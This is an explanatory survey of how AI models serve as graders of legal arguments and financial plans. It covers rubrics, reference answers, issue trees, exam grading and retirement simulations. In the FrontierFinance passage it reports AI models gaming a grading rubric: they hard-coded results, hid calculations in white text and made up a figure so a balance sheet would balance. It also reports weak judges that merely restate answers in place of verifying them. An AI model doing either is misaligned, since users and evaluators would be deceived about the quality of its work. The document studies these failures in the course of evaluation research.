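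A correct reference also has a drawback, because it shows only one way to be right. If, in the reference, a couple works two more years, an equally suitable plan to retire now will look like a mistake. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes how judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference, and how, when they have only a reference, they give low scores to correct answers that it omits. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't fix those low scores if all the judges make the same error.

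The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with official answers, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 88.3% of the answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which amounted to about 15% of the answers the researchers considered correct. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official answer. Nagl reports that in BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, the judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning from the reference. BFF-Bench could hardly have shown a judge rejecting correct answers that differ from the reference, because its questions had one right answer and its markers graded by the reference.

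A grading scheme can reduce the problem by specifying which parts of the reference earn points. In a study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, a grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did. With both, GPT-5's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study had only 87 student papers. A scheme for legal answers must also allow defensible alternatives, or the judge will reject them just as it does with a reference.

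### A judge that can read filings and spreadsheets

Some work is too large to compare with a single reference answer. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) had AI models build complete financial spreadsheets for 25 tasks. One task, about buying the games company Electronic Arts with mostly borrowed money, required five-year forecasts, a repayment schedule, estimates of the investors' returns and a slide presentation recommending whether to go ahead. Finance professionals who did ten of the tasks took an average of 18 hours on each.

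The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one tool for querying company filings held by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and another for reading and analysing Excel files. When it gave each spreadsheet an overall score out of 100, using short instructions by someone without financial expertise, its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the human grades. The correlation rose to 0.63 when it worked through an expert's rubric category by category.

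The judge had both tools each time, so the tools alone achieved little. A judge that can open any filing still needs to know what to look up. The short instructions mentioned accurate data and working formulas, but not which figures mattered for a particular kind of spreadsheet or how serious each fault was.

A correlation of 0.63 means the judge's scores account for about 40% of the variation in the human grades. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.84, because people graded only 20 AI-built spreadsheets, two for each of ten tasks.

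The judge also graded too generously, even with the rubric. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% over all 25 tasks. Human graders, who marked only ten tasks, gave averages of 70.9% and 61.8%. The sets of tasks differ, but the judge also overestimated AI work on the tasks they shared. For six of the ten Opus spreadsheets, the human graders thought starting again would be quicker than repairing the work, which the judge's 83% average doesn't show.

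Krumdick and colleagues don't say which faults the judge missed, but many of the faults people found are hard to see in the displayed numbers. Both AI models often typed in results instead of formulas, so the spreadsheet looked complete but wouldn't update if an interest rate changed. One hid about 88 rows of unlabelled calculations in white text to imitate a built-in Excel function. Both had also received the rubric, and some of their work met its wording but not its purpose. For example, when assets equal liabilities plus equity, it normally suggests that a balance sheet's figures fit together, but some sheets balanced only because the AI model had made up a figure.

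The human graders agreed with each other much more closely than the judge agreed with them. Two or three people with finance degrees graded each AI-built spreadsheet, and their scores had a correlation of 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with the lead expert's. They weren't fully independent, since a finance analyst guided them and verified their scorecards. Most were also more used to building templates than to building such spreadsheets from scratch. They disagreed mostly about whether another analyst could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether a number was right.

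### What documents, calculators and quotations leave unchecked

In the lease question, a judge given the text of IFRS 16 can confirm that Abigail may use the simple treatment for telephones. But if an answer adds that "low value" means about $5,000, the judge might mark this correct statement as invented, because the figure appears only in a separate document that explains the reasons behind the standard. In law, a judge can also make the opposite mistake and confirm a claim that is no longer good law, because it has a court decision but not the later one that overruled it.

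A calculator is useful to a judge because, as Nagl notes, models make mistakes in addition, but it can't check whether the inputs are right. It can confirm that 10,500 × 9/12 is 7,875 and that 10,500 × 8/12 is 7,000, but someone still has to notice that the lease ran for nine months of 2023. Similarly, a retirement plan can have perfect arithmetic but assume an 11% return every year. Checking that assumption requires evidence about returns, and checking its consequences may require simulating the plan.

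Tools help most when the work itself provides a clear test. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews an experiment on 55 software tasks in which the judge could examine the intermediate steps and check, for example, whether the code compiled. Its decisions differed from the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. Whether code compiles is a clear test, but a spreadsheet can run without errors and still give a company an absurd value, and a legal memo can't be run.

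A judge may also award points for something the answer never said. A quotation check catches this by having a program search the answer for the passage the judge quotes. If the program can't find the passage, the judge has made the error, and Nagl recommends running the judge again or having a person check, never deducting points from the answer. A passage that is in the answer may still not mean what the judge says it means. Nagl points out that a student may state a rule in order to reject it, and the search will find the rule either way. When the judge marks something as missing, it has no passage to quote, so it has to give a reason instead.

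The same kind of search can check an answer's quotations against its sources. It would catch a memo that attributes an invented sentence to a judgment, but not a memo that quotes a dissenting opinion as if it were the court's ruling.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built quotation checks into a grading system called RULERS. A model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist that applies to every answer in the task. For each item, the judge decides whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text, which a program then checks. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded examples converts the results to the human grading scale.

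On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.44 when it read the rubric and gave a score. On summaries, the figures were 0.42 and 0.17, although RULERS wasn't the best method there with the two Llama judges. The comparison doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because RULERS also adjusted its scores to the human scale and the competing methods didn't. Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of fixed criteria, evidence and adjustment. They didn't test legal or financial work.

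### When the judge is weaker than the model it grades

New models are often better than the judges that grade them, and cheap judges are attractive when a benchmark needs tens of thousands of verdicts. A weaker judge can still grade adequately if an expert has already worked out what a correct answer contains. In BFF-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the expert's answer, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached only 0.47 without it. PRBench's judge, o4-mini, also relies on an expert's work when it checks whether an answer names a particular case.

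The judge still needs to be capable enough to make the comparison. Wang and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-4.1 the same expert criteria for ProfBench and measured how closely each model agreed with experts. Their scale goes up to 100 and gives yes and no verdicts equal weight.

| Judge | All criteria | Finance criteria | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 71.0 | $11.31 |
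| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.4 | 69.1 | $2.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | 66.7 | $0.56 |

The mini version matched the full one at a fifth of the cost, but the nano version fell well behind. It did worse even when it only had to check whether an answer had extracted the right information. So a firm with a good rubric can't assume that the cheapest judge will be good enough.

Without expert help, a weak judge may only appear to check an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the reasoning behind judges' verdicts on programming problems. For two of its combinations of judge and answering model, the judge had taken shortcuts in 92% to 100% of the cases where it accepted a wrong answer. The most common shortcut was to restate the answer's claims as if that verified them. Reviewers also considered 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections lucky, because the judge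 hadn't done the work to justify them. Agreement figures count these lucky verdicts as successes, so the figures may not hold up on the next set of answers.

Expert material also fails to bring the AI judge's scores close to the experts' when the judge has to decide how much an error matters. Nagl describes a Polish study in which AI models wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies members of the public-procurement appeals board. The AI judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The sample is tiny, but the scores were far apart. A rule listing the fatal errors in advance might have helped, though the study didn't test one.

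## Grading the logic of a legal argument

A judge with the right sources still has to check that each step of an argument supports the next. Law schools teach students to argue in four steps, called IRAC: issue, rule, application of the rule to the facts, and conclusion. *MASLegalBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, calls application the core of the method because that step explains why each rule does or does not apply.

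### What makes an argument coherent

A legal argument is coherent if it meets five conditions:

- It states the issue.
- It gives the rule with all its elements, the conditions that must hold before the rule takes effect.
- It ties each element to facts of the case.
- Its conclusion follows from the earlier steps.
- No step contradicts another.

Suppose a lease ends on 30 June. The tenant can renew it only by giving written notice at least 30 days before that date, so by 31 May. She emails the landlord on 10 June, 20 days before the end. An AI model argues:

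> The lease allows the tenant to renew by written notice. On 10 June she emailed the landlord to say she was renewing. An email is a written communication, so the renewal is valid.

A judge that gives one overall score could easily pass this. The argument quotes a real requirement, applies it to a real fact and reaches a clear conclusion. A judge that checks each element would find the gap:

| Check | What the argument does | Met? |
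|---|---|---|
| Issue | Addresses whether the renewal is valid | Yes |
| Rule: written notice | States it | Yes |
| Rule: 30 days before the end | Leaves it out | No |
| Facts: written notice | Points to the email | Yes |
| Facts: 30 days before the end | Never compares 10 June with 31 May | No |
| Conclusion follows | Only one of the two elements has support | No |
| No contradiction | Contains none | Yes |

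The argument still meets four of the seven checks (57%), so a judge that only counted them might pass it too. The check on the conclusion works better as a requirement for passing, regardless of how many other checks the argument meets.

The judge also needs the lease or a rubric that lists both elements. Without either, it would have only the shortened rule, and the conclusion does follow from that rule. So a judge can look for contradictions using the argument alone, but it needs an outside source to tell whether the rule is complete.

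### Coherent, correct and persuasive

A coherent argument can be wrong in law. Suppose the model had written that a statute shortens all renewal periods to 14 days, that 20 days is more than 14, and that the renewal is therefore valid. Each step follows, but if no such statute exists, the advice is wrong. An argument can also reach the right result from a reason that doesn't support it, as in "The notice was in writing, so the renewal is invalid."

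The facts in a legal argument can also be wrong. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that IRAC has no separate step for establishing the facts and the evidence for them. An argument can therefore apply every element of a rule correctly while relying on an email that the tenant never sent.

Opposite legal positions can both be coherent. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), two AI judges scored 1,400 pieces of reasoning about patents on five yes-or-no checks, including whether the reasoning used the right legal test and pointed to specific passages. Both judges scored lenient and strict positions about equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the different positions averages of 4.68 to 4.83 out of 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the harsher judge, gave them 3.81 to 4.04. A client therefore can't use a high score on such a checklist to predict which position a court would accept.

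Some grading schemes separate legal accuracy from reasoning. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes how a person with legal training graded each explanation for LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, once for correctness and once for analysis. Misstating the rule counted as a correctness error, and good analysis had to draw inferences from the facts. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has 12,337 criteria, including 3,947 for legal accuracy and 4,151 for reasoning and logic. Experts write separate criteria for citing a provision, identifying its conditions and applying it to the facts, so an answer can't earn full credit just by naming the right article.

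Other schemes grade logic and legal accuracy together. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) has a judge grade logical coherence as A, B or C. The lowest grade covers both disorganised logic and incorrect application of legal provisions. A well-organised argument that misapplies the law can therefore get the same C as a disorganised one, and the writer can't tell from the grade which problem to fix.

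Persuasiveness is also a separate quality, because it depends on the reader. Writing confidently and citing several cases on whether emails count as writing would make the lease argument more convincing without fixing it. Advocates need to persuade, so a rubric may reward style, but it should do so under a separate criterion.

### Starting from the issues a court decided

Someone has to list the elements of a legal argument before a grader can check them. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) takes them from court judgments. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean judgments in civil and administrative cases. An AI model turned each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top. Below them are the issues the order depends on, then the sub-issues that decide those issues. Each entry records what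 a party argued and what the court concluded. The researchers corrected the 300 trees in the test set by hand.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. The policy covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would have counted as an external cause, but a pre-existing medical condition would not. The court dismissed the claim.

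AI models received the facts and had to predict the order and explain it. OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the person had choked. Lee and colleagues call this a deduction error, because the model addressed the issue but reasoned badly about it. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, a small Korean model, made what they call a decomposition error by not splitting the question into the three conditions. The lease argument has the same fault, since it doesn't address whether the notice was on time.

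An answer can earn up to 10 points. It gets 5 if it predicts the court's order. Another 2 points are for coverage and 3 are for correctness, each divided equally among the issues below the top of the tree. The answer earns an issue's coverage share by addressing it, and the correctness share by also reaching the court's conclusion on it. For the lease, a tree would have two issues, writing and timing. The argument covers one and gets it right, which earns 1 point for coverage and 1.5 for correctness. It gets nothing for the result, so it scores 2.5.

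Seven licensed lawyers in two groups checked answers to 44 of the problems, with about 300 issues in total. The two groups' scores agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and the small model Gemma 3 4B at only 0.20. Half of each score depends on whether the answer predicts the court's order, which is fairly easy to check, so these figures don't show how well the lawyers and model judges agreed about the reasoning alone.

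Comparing individual issues is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely missed an issue that the lawyers had credited, but it often credited issues they had not, accepting legal concepts that resembled the ones in the tree but were different. In the lease case, such a judge might accept "the landlord received proper notice" as covering the deadline.

Lee and colleagues also had AI judges give each answer a single score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment in front of them. The AI judges agreed more when they used the issue trees. The lawyers gave no overall scores, so this comparison does not show whether the trees bring the AI judges' grading closer to that of lawyers.

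LEGIT checks only part of an argument's coherence. For each issue, the grading model checks whether the answer mentions it and reaches the court's conclusion, but not whether the answer derives its main conclusion from the sub-issues. An answer could receive full marks for listing the right findings in any order without connecting them. The dataset also excludes cases that typically depend on a judge's discretion, such as compensation for pain and suffering, so it can't show how well the method handles a rule that requires a court to weigh several factors.

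### Starting from the sentences of the answer

Most legal questions have no court judgment from which to take the issues. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) start from the answer being graded. They asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers generally check one assertion at a time against the contract, decide whether it is relevant, and look for omissions.

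LeMAJ has a model follow the same procedure for questions about contracts. It splits the answer into single assertions and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds important points that the answer left out and labels them missing. Three ratios follow from the counts:

correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

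A relevance score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

One question was about the payment terms of a service contract. The judge marked as correct the assertions that the terms depend on a schedule and that customers must pay invoices within 45 days. It marked as irrelevant the assertion that an order form may set different terms. It added one missing point, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 2/2, or 1, while precision, recall and the relevance score are all 2/3.

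A lawyer could well object to one of those labels, because a customer whose order form says 30 days would want to know that the form overrides the 45 days. People also found relevance hard to judge. Two legal experts gave the same relevance score to 53% of 150 answers when they graded whole answers, and to 54% when they labelled assertions. Splitting the answers into assertions raised their agreement on correctness from 77% to 88%.

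Enguehard and colleagues compared experts' scores with those of the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For correctness, the correlation was 0.26 on contracts from the legal technology company Robin AI, where many of the researchers work, and 0.70 on 170 answers to LegalBench questions. The correlation for the general-purpose correctness judge mentioned earlier was below 0.1 on both sets. The gap between 0.26 and 0.70 is hard to interpret because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a few verdicts can change the correlation a lot, and because the researchers had added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set.

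On the lease argument, LeMAJ's labels would be more useful than its scores. The judge should mark three assertions correct (the lease allows renewal by written notice, the tenant emailed on 10 June, an email is writing), one incorrect (the renewal is valid) and one missing (the 30-day deadline). Those labels give scores of 0.75 for correctness and 0.86 for relevance, which are high for advice that could lead the tenant to lose her home. A lawyer who reads the labels would immediately see the incorrect conclusion and the missing deadline.

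The method also relies on the judge to notice what is missing, whereas a rubric lists in advance what a good answer must contain. Nagl adds that splitting up an answer only organises the checking. It provides no weights or grade.

### Checking form before substance

*LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) grades a smaller unit, the legal proposition, which is a single statement of what the law is. It corresponds to the rule step of an argument. The judge first checks the proposition's form. A valid proposition needs three components, called stance, object and specification. The object must be a norm, not a fact, so "the tenant emailed on 10 June" can't serve as a rule.

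The judge assesses substance only after checking form. It gives 1 to 3 points for each of five qualities: fidelity to the source, independence from the facts of the particular case, generality, conciseness, and independence from references to the legal source. It then gives an overall score. "A tenant may renew by giving written notice" would pass the check on form because it states a norm, but it should lose points for fidelity because it omits the deadline set by the lease.

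Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 propositions that two AI models drew from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law graded them. The open model GPT-oss agreed with the two graders at 0.91 and 0.93 when it followed the steps, and at 0.85 when it gave only an overall score. The graders agreed with each other at 0.94.

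These figures use Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that avoids the distortion kappa shows when most verdicts are the same. They make the agreement look more impressive than it is, because most propositions earned top marks and a lenient judge would often match the graders. Two other AI judges gave every proposition the maximum. GPT-oss had also written half of the propositions it graded.

The graders gave propositions from well-known cases an average of 2.66 out of 3 and those from recent cases 2.35, but GPT-oss's scores showed no significant difference between the two. The steps brought the judge's scores closer to the experts' on average, but the judge still had trouble telling good work from very good work. The study graded one statement at a time, so it did not test whether a judge can follow an argument from the rule to the conclusion.

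### Defensible alternatives

Breaking an argument into steps makes it harder to grade a good answer that takes different steps from the reference answer. German examination law protects defensible alternatives, which are well-argued solutions that differ from the reference answer. An examiner may not mark a solution wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, and courts review this point in full. Nagl explains that the protection covers the result but not the mark, so a weakly argued alternative may still earn fewer points.

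LEGIT can't give this protection because it treats the court's conclusion on each issue as the only correct one. An answer that used a strong dissent's reasoning would lose points for correctness, although it might keep its points for coverage.

If an alternative answer differs only in its conclusion, the criterion can give credit for the argument instead. For example, "Discusses whether an email counts as written notice and supports its view from the wording or purpose of the lease" allows either conclusion, while "Concludes that an email counts as written notice" fails every answer that says no.

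The problem is harder when the alternative removes a later step. Nagl gives an abstract example, which also fits the lease. Question A, worth 4 points, is whether an email counts as written notice. Step B, worth 6 points, is whether the notice came in time and, if not, whether the landlord excused the delay. If the email isn't written notice, there is no notice whose timing matters, and B doesn't arise. Suppose one candidate answers yes and makes a few mistakes in B, while another argues convincingly for no and stops:

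| Candidate | Points for A | Points for B | Score out of 10 | Score out of the points that arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Answers no | 4 | Does not arise | 40% | 100% |

If the score is divided by 10, the second candidate gets 40% despite making no mistakes, a fail if the pass mark were 50%. The candidate loses 6 points for leaving out work that the solution didn't need. If the score is divided by 4, the candidate gets a perfect score for less than half the work, and this answer ranks above one that dealt with both questions. Neither denominator is fair, and marking B "not applicable" doesn't settle which to use.

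The examiner has to decide how to make the two paths comparable. One way is to require every candidate to discuss B in the alternative, beginning with "even if the email counts as written notice", so that both candidates can earn 10 points. German exams call this a *Hilfsgutachten*, or auxiliary opinion, and careful lawyers do the same in practice. Another way is to write separate criteria for the "no" path that award points for equally demanding legal work, even if the text is shorter. Software can apply either rule but has no basis for choosing one. If an answer takes a path that the rubric doesn't cover, Nagl recommends sending it to the examiner.

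The judge also has to record why B is absent, because different reasons deserve different marks. The candidate may have had a good reason to stop at A, may have stopped because of a mistake in A, or may have answered yes to A and then forgotten B. If an answer contradicts itself, for example by rejecting the email as notice and later calling the notice timely, the judge must not choose a path just because it earns more marks.

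### Follow-on errors

A follow-on error is a step that is wrong only because an earlier step was wrong. Suppose a candidate misreads the lease as ending on 31 July. The email of 10 June then arrives 51 days before the end, so the candidate finds the notice timely and the renewal valid. The end date, the finding on timing and the conclusion all differ from the reference answer, but the candidate made only one mistake and reasoned correctly from it.

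German examination law doesn't let an examiner count the same error twice, although the examiner can decide how much weight to give its consequences. A fair judge would therefore check the later steps against the candidate's own end date. If the candidate had written that 51 days was too short to meet a 30-day deadline, that would be a new error and count separately.

LEGIT's scoring shows how far a score can fall when one mistake is counted repeatedly. Take a simplified version of the insurance tree with four issues: whether the policy covers the death, and whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external. Suppose an answer discusses all four but wrongly finds that the cause was external, and therefore concludes that the policy covers the death and that the insurer must pay. It earns 2 points for discussing all four issues, 1.5 for its two correct findings and nothing for the order,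 so it loses 6.5 of the 10 points because of one mistake and scores 3.5. An answer that guessed the order correctly but discussed none of the issues would score 5.

This makes more sense for LEGIT than it would for an exam, because its main purpose is to predict what courts decide. Lee and colleagues found that answers with no sub-issues, or with wrong conclusions on them, were much more likely to get the main issue wrong. In a law firm, a letter telling the tenant that she has renewed is dangerous even if its reasoning from the wrong date is sound. The firm needs a judge that checks the result against the lease, but a supervisor who wants to train the letter's author also needs to know that the mistake was a misread date and not bad logic. Separate scores for coherence and correctness would meet both needs.

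Nagl searched for studies up to October 2026 and found none that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. The closest evidence is a study of Thai bar exams in which three examiners disagreed about how to grade a point the official rules did not cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Because the examiners disagreed about how to grade an answer, not about a candidate's alternative solution, the result is only weak evidence that model judges favour the more common view.

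A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. A researcher could take a good answer, change an early decision and rewrite the later steps to match. The score should then fall only as far as the examiner's rule allows. Adding a new mistake to a later step would show whether the judge had become too forgiving.

### A judge that saw an error and called it minor

The study of Poland's procurement exam mentioned earlier, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025), shows what an AI grader can miss even when it is given the correct analysis. Three AI models sat the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment from the facts of a case. Passing required 50 of 100 points and no fundamental error. GPT-4o graded the drafts using eight broad criteria and a twelve-point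 answer key.

| Judgment written by | Use of law (of 30): committee | Use of law: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee | Language: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The committee and the judge nearly agreed about the language of the two better drafts but disagreed completely about the law. The case involved a company whose bid included an incomplete document. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law obliged the public buyer to ask for the missing part, so the company should win its appeal. The draft by Bielik, a Polish model, relied instead on Article 107(3), which concerns documents that a bidder may not supplement. GPT-4o identified the mistake but called it a "minor discrepancy" and took off 2 of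 the 30 points.

GPT-4o overlooked other errors. The committee found that Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described its provisions as "correctly referenced". Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided, and its order on costs contradicted its reasons. A check for coherence should catch both errors. All three drafts mishandled the costs, and GPT-4o never mentioned the mistake, even though the answer key gave the right allocation. It instead criticized unclear section titles, long sentences and a lack of detail.

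Good prose appealed to the committee's members too. At first glance, the drafts also seemed legally sound to them, and they changed their minds only after a closer reading. One criticism of GPT-4.1's draft was that it invented a problem that wasn't in the case.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the committee knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made its grading harsher, although its members denied this. The grading design probably also contributed to the gap. GPT-4o was given the right answers but no criterion that tied points to any one of them, so it could treat applying the wrong paragraph of Article 107 as a minor error. A yes-or-no criterion for whether the draft applies Article 107(2) to the missing document would have left less room for that. Karp and colleagues didn't try one, but it would be easy to test on the same three drafts with a current model as the judge.

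## Testing whether a financial plan survives bad outcomes

A grader can check most of a legal argument's logic on the page, but a financial plan also depends on what happens in future years. A plan's robustness is how well it still meets the client's goals when returns, income, inflation or lifespan turn out badly. Of two plans that read equally well, one may run out of money ten years before the other. To find out, someone has to follow each plan through bad years, usually in a simulation.

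### The same returns in a different order

Suppose a retired couple has $1,000,000 invested and withdraws $50,000 at the start of each year. Over three years, the investments return −20%, +10% and +25%. The table shows the year-end balances with the returns in that order and in reverse.

| Year | Loss first | Balance | Loss last | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20% | $760,000 | +25% | $1,187,500 |
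| 2 | +10% | $781,000 | +10% | $1,251,250 |
| 3 | +25% | $913,750 | −20% | $961,000 |

Without withdrawals, the couple ends with $1,100,000 in either order. With withdrawals, an early loss leaves them with $47,250 less than a late one, because the money they withdraw after the loss is no longer invested during the recovery. If they had left the second year's $50,000 invested, it would have grown by 37.5% with the early loss but shrunk by 12% with the late one.

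A written plan would probably state the average return, which is 5% a year in both cases. At a steady 5%, the couple would have $992,119 after three years, more than with either order of returns. A judge could check that arithmetic and find no errors.

### Success rates and what they leave out

Planning software usually deals with this problem through Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan through many random futures:

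1. The planner enters the client's assets, yearly savings, planned spending and retirement date.
2. The program draws a random investment return for each year.
3. It works through the years in order, adding savings, subtracting spending and applying the returns.
4. It repeats the process, often 1,000 times, with new returns each time.
5. It reports the success rate, which is the share of runs in which the money lasts.

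The three returns above have six possible orders, which make a very small simulation. Suppose the couple needs at least $920,000 after three years. The six final balances are $913,750, $921,250, $932,500, $946,000, $955,000 and $961,000. Five meet that goal, so the success rate is 83%. The one failure is only $6,250 short, but the rate would still be 83% if that order had left the couple with nothing.

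The economist Laurence Kotlikoff objects to success rates for this reason. In a blog post, he describes a planner who raises a client's success rate from 35% to 85% by moving the client's money into stocks. The planner never mentions that in the other 15% of runs, the client uses up all their assets during retirement. The rate also doesn't show whether the move to stocks made the remaining failures worse.

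Planners reply that clients don't keep spending the same amount while their savings collapse. In ThinkAdvisor's *To Change Your Clients' View of Retirement, Stop Using This Phrase* (2025), the planner Michael Kitces says he no longer uses "probability of failure" with clients, partly because people adjust along the way. In the example above, if the couple withdraws $45,000 instead of $50,000 in any year that follows a loss, the success rate rises to 100%, and they end with $920,625 even in the worst order.

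*The Problems with Monte Carlo are in Your Mind* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) defends Monte Carlo simulation by arguing that the fault lies in assuming fixed spending. But it also criticises the pass-or-fail measure for ignoring the size of a failure. Calling a failure an "adjustment" doesn't solve that, because clients still don't know how large the adjustment would be, as Financial Planning's *Making Monte Carlo results more relevant with the right level of abstraction* acknowledges. Suppose two couples each spend $60,000 a year and have a success rate of 85%. Pensions pay the first couple $50,000 a year and the second $15,000. If their investments run out, the first couple has to cut spending by 17% and the second by 75%.

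A rubric that gives points for reporting a high success rate would rate these plans equally. A better criterion would be how far spending falls, and at what age, in the worst tenth of the runs.

Kotlikoff prefers to calculate the highest living standard that a household can sustain. He gave his own program, MaxiFi, and three chatbots the details of an invented New Jersey couple with three children, and fixed the investment return so that there was only one right answer. MaxiFi put the couple's discretionary spending for the year at $43,347. Claude's figure was $53,546, ChatGPT's was about zero and Perplexity's was about −$134,000. Kotlikoff sells MaxiFi and treats its output as correct, so the test isn't neutral. But the chatbots' answers differ, so at most one can be right, whatever the true figure is. A judge that saw only one of the answers would miss the disagreement that shows most of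 them are wrong.

### Following a chatbot's advice for a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who asked a chatbot for advice every year and followed it. First they asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of 952 people and dropped the rest as inauthentic or too vague.

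They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The program records the person's age, income, job status and assets.
2. It picks messages by a survey respondent in similar circumstances and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's.
3. GPT-5.2 replies with advice in 200 words or fewer.
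4. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four types of investment.
5. The program randomly draws pay, job changes and investment returns, which determine where the person starts the next year.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the respondents actually did and with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest to keep their standard of living steady. The people in the theoretical model faced the same random events as those who followed GPT-5.2.

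Following the advice would greatly improve many people's savings. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial assets, but almost all the simulated people who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no stocks, while nearly all the simulated people eventually owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The share they held in stocks declined after about age 45, as the theory recommends.

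The advice worked much less well after a job loss. Income fell by roughly half, and the spending that GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage, even though people had built up savings for such an event. In the theoretical model, spending barely fell because people drew on their savings. The simulation showed that the advice didn't use people's savings properly, but a judge reading the replies could easily miss this. About 84% of the replies mentioned keeping money within easy reach, usually in an emergency fund, so most would meet a criterion that requires one.

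The advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means buying and selling to restore the intended mix of investments. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend where to put new savings, without suggesting changes to existing investments. If stocks rise faster than bonds, they become a larger part of the portfolio, so a later crash does more damage. In the simulation, the share of stocks drifted almost one for one with the market. An earlier study of real households, cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, found about half as much drift.

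The advice for retirees was very cautious. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of assets or less, whereas almost nobody in the theoretical model withdrew so little. Such small withdrawals make retirees less likely to run out of money, but leave them living on less than they could. A test that only counted how often clients ran out of money would score this advice highly, however much spending they gave up.

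Some of these weaknesses came from how people asked for advice. Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a detailed prompt that listed the person's finances, stated the economic assumptions and asked for professional advice based on life cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, but the portfolios still drifted. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra responded to the ordinary messages in much the same way as GPT-5.2.

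The study tests asking for new advice each year, and a single long-term plan might do better or worse. GPT-5.2 answers each year's message without access to its recommendation from the year before, and the message usually comes from a different respondent. A planner who had told a client to build an emergency fund would presumably remember that advice when the client lost their job.

### Errors in the translation and the assumed economy

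Written advice has to be turned into numbers before a program can simulate it, and this can change the advice. In the published example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 a year before tax and $62,223 after it, and has $17,938 in cash and bonds. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses and investing 15–25% of gross pay. It also suggested moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. GPT-5 Mini translated this into $44,378 a year of spending, $5,400 of new savings in cash and bonds, and $12,445 for stock funds.

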